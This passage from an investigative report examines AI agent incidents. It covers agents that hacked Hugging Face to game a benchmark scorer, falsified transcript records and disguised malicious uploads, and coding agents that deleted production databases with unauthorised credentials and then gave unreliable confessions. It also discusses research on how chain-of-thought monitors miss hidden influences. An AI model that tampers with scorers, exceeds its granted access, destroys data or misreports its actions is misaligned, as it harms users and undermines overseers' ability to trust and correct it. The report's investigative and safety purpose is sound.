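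The share of agents interested in tampering depends on the definition. METR's classifier found clear interest in at least 20% of agents, though METR thinks the classifier interpreted the question narrowly. Earlier estimates of around 50% were looser and included some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

When agents reasoned about hiding something, they usually meant to hide it from the scorer or a security check blocking their next step, and only rarely from a person. The few examples aimed at people include malicious submissions to Hugging Face with innocuous descriptions such as "standalone metadata test". In another case, an agent choosing between stolen credentials picked the account that looked better established, because a request from that account for access to a dataset was more likely to be approved.

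Counting what agents wrote about deceiving people will understate how many people they could deceive, because an innocuous description may mislead a Hugging Face employee even if the agent never mentioned employees in its chain of thought. METR also searched for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them told a human. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others raised the matter on the message board instead.

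METR's searches missed a good deal, which affects how reliable these findings are. An earlier sweep for deception missed the falsified tool calls entirely. METR discovered them during follow-up work on the third visit, and only then ran a sweep for transcript tampering. The wording of the earlier question may partly explain the miss. On the second visit, METR had asked the classifier about deceiving humans or evading detection by them, but the agents had falsified records with a scorer in mind. Investigators who ask about one audience can miss concealment meant for another, even when the evidence is in the transcripts.

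The dedicated sweep also missed several known cases, including falsified results in the transcript of PHASEONE10841, the board's founder. METR therefore treats 96 as a minimum, but it does not give a miss rate. If the sweep missed one case in four, the true number would be 128, or about 10% of the transcripts. People could have measured the miss rate by reading a random sample of transcripts in full and counting the cases the classifier had missed. But most transcripts were many millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so even a small sample would have taken more time than the investigators had.

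### Why the agents joined in

To find out what had drawn agents into the attack, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July. Sol could assign several motives to the same agent:

- Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it.
- Eighty-nine wanted a solution to their task or records of other runs.
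- Sixty-six wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- Forty-four were exploring opportunistically.
- Twenty-five had received an assignment from another agent, and the same number wanted to reset their target program.
- Twenty-one wanted to help other agents.

When Sol had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60% of agents and interest in solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR often found these motives hard to separate, since an agent might look for the record of another run to see how the scorer had treated it.

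These figures support METR's conclusion that the attack had more to do with the scorer than with stealing answers, since many agents believed their task had no solution to steal. But the gap between 97 and 89 is too small to establish that conclusion, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The sample also covers a single hour, when news of a working attack was spreading fast on the board. The agents that had started looking for credentials two days earlier may have had other reasons.

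The agents generally knew that they were going beyond their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found many statements to that effect and no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test. One agent summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Objections occasionally made a difference. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it might write to a dataset's owner from a hijacked e-mail account, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset.

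### A participant as the analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of this analysis. For each sweep, Sol read every transcript in sections short enough to process at once, listed the entries that showed the behaviour in question, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other Sol agents read the top-rated entries and some random ones and wrote reports on them. METR ran twelve such sweeps over the full set of transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

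The investigators' analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR acknowledges that it had no time to read and use much of the material on several subjects, including joint projects and team structures. The investigators read many messages themselves, along with selected passages from many transcripts. But both the agents' shorthand and Sol's reports on it were hard to follow without a lot of context, so the investigators often had to accept Sol's account without checking it.

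An analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. METR also asked an agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked. METR expects that other errors remain.

A subtler problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When it described a malicious code change that an agent had titled as a diagnostic, it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another Sol agent to review the case. The reviewer replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the agent that made it knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too. METR warns that its examples may therefore portray the agents' reasoning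 and deceptive behaviour too charitably, or make their coordination look more impressive than it was.

The review failed because a second reading adds much less when both readers have similar biases. Commenters on the LessWrong posting of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked whether METR could have used a model from another company, or one with published weights. The report does not address this. A rival model would also have had biases, but probably not all the same ones, and the investigators could have focused their limited reading time on cases where the two models disagreed. METR did use a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by subject, but it belongs to the same family as Sol.

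METR could not rule out that Sol had lied, and added that reading about agents that colluded might have made collusion more likely. One of the investigators wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect the models to sabotage the work. That seems right for July, because the agents tampered to pass a test and Sol had no comparable stake in what METR wrote. But it is a judgement about the model's motives, which the investigation could not test, and it would be a poor assumption when the analyst might gain from hiding something.

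Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The number of messages comes from text patterns, so anyone with the data could repeat the count. A traced message can be checked against the tool call that posted it, and falsified results of the kind METR found are obvious on inspection. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's classification of each transcript, though the sharp rise in messages about Hugging Face on 11 July supports the general scale. The findings on the motives of the 100 agents and the rarity of reasoning about human detection depend most on Sol's judgment, because Sol had to interpret what other agents meant. A charitable reader would tend to find fewer cases of such reasoning. METR believes that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that no group of people could have covered this much material in six days.

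## Can an agent's own explanation be believed?

METR could read what the July agents had written while they worked, but it could not question the main model. In smaller incidents, a user usually asks the agent what went wrong and posts its answer, while the reasoning and logs stay private. Headlines then present the answer as a confession, although it may be the least reliable account the agent produced.

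### During, at the end, and afterwards

The agent in the mail-order shop could account for the 900 missing rows at three different moments.

The agent writes a chain of thought while it works. Suppose it wrote, just before its final message, that the repair had failed and that the owner was unlikely to count the rows. Because this text came before the message, it can prove that the agent had registered the failure when it claimed success, but it can't rule out other influences on the message.

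The agent's final report proves what the agent told the owner, and the tool results show that this was false, but the report doesn't include the agent's reasons for saying it.

The next day the owner finds the damage and asks the agent why it lied. The model writes its answer from her question and whatever text is still in the conversation. Nothing guarantees that the answer reflects what produced the earlier message, and her question already implies what sort of answer she expects. The reply doesn't prove what the agent did or why, but it may mention something she can check.

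### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when its queries returned nothing, and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It rated the severity of the damage 95 out of 100, Tom's Hardware reported. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post on 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

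| Claim | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from a live database | Lemkin and the agent | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on 20 July |
| The agent acted during a freeze | Lemkin and the agent | Masad accepted the complaint about the freeze and promised a planning-only mode, but Replit published no transcript |
| The data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Lemkin | Rests on his posts |
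| Nobody could restore the data | The agent | False: Lemkin recovered it |
| The agent invented records | AI Investigations, working from public accounts | Nobody verified it independently, and Masad's response as Fortune reports it does not mention it |
| The agent panicked | The agent | Nobody verified it |

Masad also said Replit had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. AI Investigations reviewed the case in June 2026 and listed no published investigation.

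The agent's answers to Lemkin therefore mixed a true admission with a false one, and the false one made the damage look worse than it was. People tend to believe admissions because few of us volunteer damaging falsehoods about ourselves. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which has no job to lose and may apologize extravagantly because the conversation is angry. The agent's claim that it "panicked" is weak evidence for the same reason. A database log couldn't confirm that claim, though it could show whether queries had come back empty just before the deletion.

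The false claim about the rollback may not have been concealment. Lemkin thought the agent had either made it up or not known about the recovery options, and no published evidence shows that it had seen those options before it answered. The invented records would be better evidence of concealment, but only if someone could show when the agent created them and what it already knew.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because it was wrong. Masad had confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin presumably meant the agent's claim that it was permanent. Testing that claim meant trying a rollback, which also reverts the AI's conversation context, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. The rollback that recovered the data may therefore have removed text that an investigator would have needed to find out why the agent acted.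 Lemkin had at least posted screenshots of the agent's replies.

### The PocketOS "confession"

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a separate testing (staging) environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company hosting the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the recent backups. Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer as a written confession.

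The agent declared that it had violated every principle it was given. Its more specific claims have very different standing:

- It said Crane had never asked it to delete anything. Crane agrees.
- It said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. The transcript could settle this, but Crane's post does not include it.
- It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is a claim about what drove the action, and Crane published no reasoning from before the deletion that could support it.
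- It called the deletion of a volume irreversible. Railway later recovered the data.

The last claim was wrong, but the agent had good reason to make it. Railway's documentation described such a deletion as permanent, and an employee told another customer the same in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A confession can therefore contain a false statement that only repeats what others believed.

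Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came four days later and confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and sent a valid deletion request. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface the agent used deleted immediately and made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back but does not say exactly which copy Railway used. Crane also posted that Railway had recovered the recent data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used.

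The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, so one he had created to manage web addresses could also destroy data. Abdelwahab lists several narrower types and says that this token had the broadest scope, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious to people creating tokens. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. Information Age's report contains no response from Anysphere, Cursor's maker, which would be well placed to explain why those guardrails did not stop this command.

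Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's logs can show the request but not the reasoning behind it, so he probably took the explanation from Crane's post. Crane had either inferred it or taken it from the agent. If so, the two companies' agreement on the motive adds no evidence. The Verge was more careful, warning readers in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

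The public accounts of the PocketOS incident show an unauthorised deletion but don't establish concealment. The agent seriously breached its limits by taking a credential nobody had given it for this task, but it didn't disguise the request, and it admitted the deletion when Crane asked. Crane doesn't say what the agent had reported before then. If it had said the credential problem was fixed and left out the deletion, that would have been concealment by omission.

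### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

Experimenters can test a model's stated reasons by changing one thing and seeing whether the answer changes, which nobody could do after these deletions. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In the cases where the hint had evidently changed the model's choice, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a multiple-choice question requires little written reasoning, so these rates should not be applied to a current agent on a long job.

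OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a broader version of the method, using a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). In these tests, one model performs a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests introduce a change, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the first model's answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

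The score is the product of two shares:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with a given property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

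When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, and OpenAI attributes most of the gap to short or empty chains of thought that left out what the monitor needed. Because the scores vary with length, no single figure is comparable with Anthropic's 25%. Investigators can still conclude that a very short chain of thought is poor evidence for or against misconduct.

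Astra remained harder to read even when it wrote at length in two tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions, so length was not the full explanation. OpenAI's change shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but Astra gave a reason in its chain of thought that looked independent of the change. Someone who read one of these transcripts would find a sensible argument and no sign of the influence, which is visible only when comparing many runs with and without the change.

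On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did. A final report can therefore disclose an influence that the private reasoning leaves out, so investigators should not assume that the reasoning always reveals more.

When Astra got around a constraint in a programming test, it often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's milder wording as necessarily deliberate, but an investigator who searches transcripts for words like "bypass" will miss cases described this way.

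A model can also reason without writing anything down. AISI measured the mathematics that models can do without written reasoning, expressing the difficulty as the time a person would need. It gave Astra a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for Sol. Deleting a volume takes far less thought than half an hour of mathematics, so an agent could plausibly do it without writing down any reasoning.

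A model's answers to later questions are no more dependable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or held back a correction. OpenAI's summary doesn't give a rate for this. Apollo also warns that Astra's low rate of falsification is weak evidence of its alignment, partly because Astra often wrote that it was being tested.

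### The case for explanations

An agent's reasoning can still be useful evidence. One critic of OpenAI's design choices for Astra told Fortune (2026) that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' actions alone would have shown that they were probing an outside company, but not that many of them were looking for information about a scorer. OpenAI makes a similar argument about safety tests. A model that performs badly may act the same way whether it lacks the ability or is holding back, and its reasoning may be the only way to tell which.

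The argument is stronger for difficult tasks, because a model that has to write to solve a problem will usually include some of the solution in what it writes. OpenAI reports no evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. The July agents' long preparations were therefore more likely to leave readable traces than a nine-second deletion was.

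An agent's reasoning is most useful as evidence of what it knew. It can show that a thought occurred without showing whether the thought affected what the agent did. AISI gave Astra simulated cyber tasks and closely examined a set of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. In every one of these runs, Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning, and it often exceeded them anyway. This rules out the explanation that it never thought about the limits. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how far this influenced its actions. AISI noted that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before going out of bounds.

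Incriminating reasoning deserves more weight than innocent reasoning. Models often leave out what influenced them, so an agent that misbehaved can still produce an innocent chain of thought. A written plan that the agent then carries out is much harder to explain innocently, but the investigator still has to check that the agent carried it out. In OpenAI's programming tests, the monitor wrongly flagged Sol in several cases because Sol's reasoning contained shortcuts that it had tried and then undone.

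This evidence could become even less reliable. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. Penalising models for what they write there might teach them to write something more acceptable while behaving as before. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of that kind and to keep reporting its test results for new models. An investigator should ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning, since the answer affects how far anyone can rely on that reasoning.

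Explanations given afterwards are useful mainly as leads. They are quick to obtain and can direct an investigator to a file or an instruction that would otherwise take days to find. The Replit agent, for example, correctly said that it had deleted live data, which Lemkin needed to know at once.

### How to test an explanation

AI Investigations calls an agent's statements about itself "artifacts, not testimony". It recommends examining the original session, a reconstruction of it and clean copies of the model, and treating the findings as rates. The steps below build on that advice and apply it to PocketOS, where anyone with the transcript and access to the model could have run a full test.

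1. Copy the session and the logs before asking anything. Every question adds text that can influence later answers, and AI Investigations begins its list of early mistakes with asking the agent why it acted.
2. Ask an open question, such as what happened between two times, and split the answer into single claims. "Why did you break the rules?" invites a list of broken rules.
3. For each claim, write down in advance what the records would show if it were true and if it were false. If the PocketOS agent had not read Railway's documentation, there should be no visit to those pages before the deletion.
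4. Check that prediction against a record the agent could not alter, such as a network log from another machine. A visit to the pages would disprove the claim. No visit would be consistent with it, though the agent might have met the same information elsewhere.
5. Put the question to the model again in fresh sessions that start from the same copied transcript, and count the answers. If 20 sessions give five different reasons, the original reason deserves little trust. If all 20 agree, the answer is stable but may still be wrong, because they all read the same text. A different model should read the transcript too. If it offers the same reason, the agent's explanation may be no more than an outsider's guess.
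6. Where the claim concerns a motive, repeat the task on an isolated copy and change the supposed cause. The PocketOS agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Investigators could run the task 20 times as it was and 20 times with the volume clearly labelled as production data. If the agent deleted the volume in 15 of the original runs and 2 of the labelled ones, its explanation would gain support. With 15 and 14, the mistaken assumption would look irrelevant.

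The last test shows how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't directly show why the model acted as it did on 24 April. If nobody can run the test, a report can state the deletion as fact but should present the motive as the agent's own later account.

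## How can established facts be separated from early and revised accounts?

Crane and Railway gave their accounts of the PocketOS deletion within days of each other, and a reader could compare them quickly. The public record of the attack on Hugging Face developed over six weeks, from 16 July to 26 August 2026, and both companies involved changed their accounts during that time. Someone who read only the first week's reports may still believe that a single agent carried out the attack over a single weekend.

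Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sorts claims about the attack under four labels. A claim is confirmed if named evidence supports it, and assessed if a named source offers it as an interpretation and states the evidence. It is unknown if the investigation has not established the answer, and corrected if a later dated statement changed it.

The label "corrected" tells readers that a claim has changed, while the other labels describe how well the evidence supports it now. A company can replace a mistake with a guess, so a corrected claim also needs a label for its current support, such as "corrected, now assessed".

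### The accounts in order

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account. The company wrote on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers. The company did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model with its safety limits defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but both guesses turned out to be wrong.

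On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the models behind the attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It said the models carried out the attack while looking for solutions to ExploitGym, when OpenAI was testing their cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called its findings preliminary. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date for the attack.

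That wording was accurate but easy to misread. OpenAI's team noticed activity on its own network on 19 July, and the two companies linked it to Hugging Face a day later, when they compared credentials. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would publish it, according to Fortune (2026).

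Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents used a hijacked application as a base for the attack, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it. Those logs would be weak evidence alone because the agents had full administrator rights there, but Hugging Face also matched them against its own platform logs.

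The figure of 17,600 actions covers more than the break-in. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* include 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. That leaves at most about 12,700 for the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions failed.

OpenAI updated its statement on 28 July to say that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

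The July sentence about upcoming releases is still accurate, but it was narrower than it sounded. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that the agents that regained administrator access to its package server on 19 July were running a different internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra. OpenAI did not intend to release that model either, and does not say that the model attacked Hugging Face. The July sentence therefore did not rule out misconduct by unreleased models related to Astra.

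Hugging Face corrected its timeline too. According to Dubach, an edit of 30 July clarified that ExploitGym's developers had no part in OpenAI's tests. The application on Modal was named after CyberGym, a related benchmark, but an unknown third party had set it up. The same edit softened the description of five customer datasets, replacing stronger language about answer keys with a statement that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection with benchmark challenges and solutions. Another edit distinguished the length of the whole campaign from the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

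OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026) used the video to compile a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It starts on 7 May, two months before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, along with METR's investigation and OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote that day that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings, so that part of the account may change again.

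### Eight claims compared

| Claim | First public version | Latest version | Source and evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | An AI agent system with an unknown model (16 July) | Agents running OpenAI's internal research model, and some running GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI: transcripts, and credentials that both companies had found | Unknown at first, now confirmed |
| Duration | "Over a weekend" (16 July) | About four and a half days in all, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face | Dubach, from Hugging Face's timeline: platform logs and logs from the agents' base | Corrected, now confirmed |
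| Data reached | Some internal datasets and several credentials (16 July) | Also five customer datasets, search metadata and four private code repositories | Schneier, quoting Hugging Face, and OpenAI: logs and transcripts | Confirmed as a minimum; full extent unknown |
| Third parties | Unnamed public services (16 July) | Four accounts on four other services; ExploitGym's developers not involved | OpenAI and Dubach: the two companies' reviews | Corrected, now confirmed; who set up the Modal application is unknown |
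| Motive | Obtaining test solutions (21 July) | Learning how the scorer worked, as well as finding solutions | METR and OpenAI: the agents' reasoning | Assessed |
| First agent-written file on the package server | 8 May (talk of 5 August) | 20 April | OpenAI: its table of dated events | Corrected, now confirmed |
| First warning inside OpenAI | Activity found internally, no date (21 July) | A staff observation in late May, then alerts on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI: its monitoring alerts and incident response | Confirmed, from OpenAI's records only |
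| Record tampering | Absent from OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Agents falsified entries in their transcripts | METR: recorded results that did not match what had happened | Confirmed; effect on OpenAI's own logs unknown |

Motive is the hardest row to label. Hugging Face presented its view as an inference, with phrases such as "we believe". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, supported part of that view when he told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because every destructive command it sent to the cloud service used a setting that only simulates the effect. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't trying to cause damage, at least in the cloud service, but it doesn't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

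OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. In its technical report, it described agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. In its summary, it added that many agents already had the flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. This fits METR's findings better. The two accounts are compatible, since a stolen solution could also have taught an agent how to satisfy the scorer. Even so, "They broke in to steal the answers" is an outdated summary, and the explanation that replaced it is still an interpretation.

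### How the starting point moved back

Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July because its recovered logs begin then. OpenAI had older records, and its later accounts reach further back:

- On 20 April an agent wrote a file to OpenAI's package server, the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed.
- On 8 May an agent in training received a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file there.
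- On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and began to answer them.
- On 26 May agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights on the server.
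- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed under the load, responders discovered the agents' administrator access.

OpenAI states that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. That is the correct date for the alert that led it to Hugging Face, but an alert on 27 June, 22 days earlier, had already shown its agents breaking out of their limits. The June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, when stopping the tests might still have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly led with the warnings.

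Responders described the message board on 27 June, eight days before the response of 5 July. OpenAI says the leaders of the later response missed the board's existence or its significance. Both statements can be true if the information stayed with the on-call staff. "OpenAI did not know" is therefore too vague to label, and a usable claim identifies the people and the date. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

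Willison's chronology of the Black Hat talk contains neither the late-May observation nor the alert of 27 June. Either OpenAI left them out of the talk or Willison left them out of his chronology, and only the video would show which. Willison also writes that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the July outage. According to OpenAI's two August documents, it preserved the server's storage, and the rebuild cleared the board as a side effect. An investigator who had only the chronology might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had destroyed evidence.

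Discovering earlier events does not necessarily change the date an attack began. The break-in at Hugging Face still began on 11 July. The file of 20 April may have been harmless, and OpenAI does not say what it contained. The earlier events explain how the agents came to have a message board and a route to the internet, but an account that calls April "the start of the attack" confuses this background with the break-in itself.

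### Why accounts change

Some accounts change only because their writers obtained more evidence. Hugging Face's notice did not indicate that its logs could identify the model, and identifying it depended on what OpenAI found in its own systems. METR's late discovery of the falsified tool calls is another example. Other accounts change because they address a broader question. Hugging Face investigated what had happened to its platform, whereas OpenAI also had to investigate how its training had produced such agents, so its inquiry went back to the spring.

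Wrong attributions are more serious because they can harm someone who did nothing. People can easily assume that the name on an application identifies its owner, and the developers of a benchmark could have been blamed for a copy that a stranger had put online. The security company SecureLayer7 made a similar mistake when it implied in its first analysis that ExploitGym was OpenAI's own benchmark. A group at the University of California, Berkeley had led the benchmark's development.

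Legal caution can keep an account vague. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, who took part in the response. It calls one of the affected services only "Organization 1". Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and one of his readers replied that the case looked more like recklessness than intent. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "unintended", an important word if intent is in dispute. Outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer chose the word, but they should treat the description as OpenAI's position until they have evidence of what its staff knew.

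Both companies also had something to gain. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is an assessment at best, not an established fact, because the system was not running at the time. The events of 27 June also showed that an alert is not enough by itself. OpenAI has since changed its rule and now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

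Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The company also hosts open models, and it recommended in its first notice that defenders keep a capable model they can run themselves. A more dramatic attack strengthens the case for both the request and the recommendation. These interests don't make the company's findings false, and the 30 July edit made the account less dramatic.

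A claim can be more credible when it hurts the person making it. OpenAI had good reason to leave out the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the run continue, so its admission of them is more credible than its estimate of how well its new monitoring would have worked, even though both claims rest on its word.

### Sound corrections and silent rewrites

A good correction has a date, leaves the old wording where readers can find it, and identifies which claim changed and what new evidence changed it. The author also corrects any figure or conclusion that depended on the mistake. In a silent rewrite, the text changes without a note or a new publication date, so a reader may notice only because an older quotation no longer matches.

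OpenAI's statement of 21 July does well on most of these points. Its updates are dated and appear above the original text, which still contains the phrase "an even more capable pre-release model". But OpenAI did not explain why it had used that phrase or mark it as superseded, so readers who skip the updates will see only the old version.

Hugging Face has not changed its first notice, which still describes the model as unknown and has no note pointing to OpenAI's statement. This preserves a record of what the company knew on 16 July, which is useful to historians of the incident, but it can mislead people who find the page through a search engine. A dated note at the top would have told them about the later statement while keeping the original text intact.

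Smaller outlets sometimes did better. SecureLayer7 opened its second article by stating and correcting its mistake about ExploitGym. The security news site breached.company told its readers that the final reports had corrected the story "most outlets ran — including ours", and listed the errors, including the claim that a single agent had acted over a weekend. A later account can also be less accurate on one point while being more accurate on most others. Hugging Face's own timeline had encouraged the belief in a single agent by referring to "the agent" throughout its summary, although its July notice had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

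Readers can't use an objection to correct an account unless the objection identifies specific errors. Reuters reported in July that the intrusion had run from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI had not connected it with its own agents until several days later. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Gridinsoft sensibly treated the delay as a reported finding rather than a confirmed one. In August OpenAI gave the same dates for the intrusion and said it had made the connection on 20 July. Other details in the Reuters report may still have been wrong.

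Readers can save a dated copy of each account and compare it with later versions. If nobody saved a copy, archived pages and news stories that quote the original closely can help.

### What "no evidence of" covers

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on its site). Such a statement is worth as much as the search behind it. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that tampering took place, and *d* the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

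*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any search, that tampering occurred. If a thorough search that would catch 90% of tampering finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If a quick search that would catch 30% finds nothing, it falls only to about 15%. Both investigators could truthfully write "we found no evidence of tampering". These numbers are invented, and companies seldom publish enough for a reader to estimate how likely a search was to catch tampering. The reader can still ask which systems the investigators searched, for which dates, and whether the intruder could have altered the logs.

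The objects a statement names matter as much. Hugging Face also wrote that its software supply chain was clean, and defined the supply chain as container images (packaged software ready to run) and published packages. OpenAI later reported that on 13 July agents had modified a private Hugging Face code repository, proposed a change and set off an automatic test run. The change never reached a release, so Hugging Face's statement was true, but a reader could have wrongly taken it to mean that nobody had touched the company's code. Dubach recommends separate sentences for access, modification and publication, which would have prevented this misreading.

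Hugging Face's statement about public datasets is harder to check. According to OpenAI, agents repurposed a public dataset repository on Hugging Face to hold private data they had taken. The statement needs a correction if the repository belonged to a user, but not if the agents had created it themselves. OpenAI does not say whose it was.

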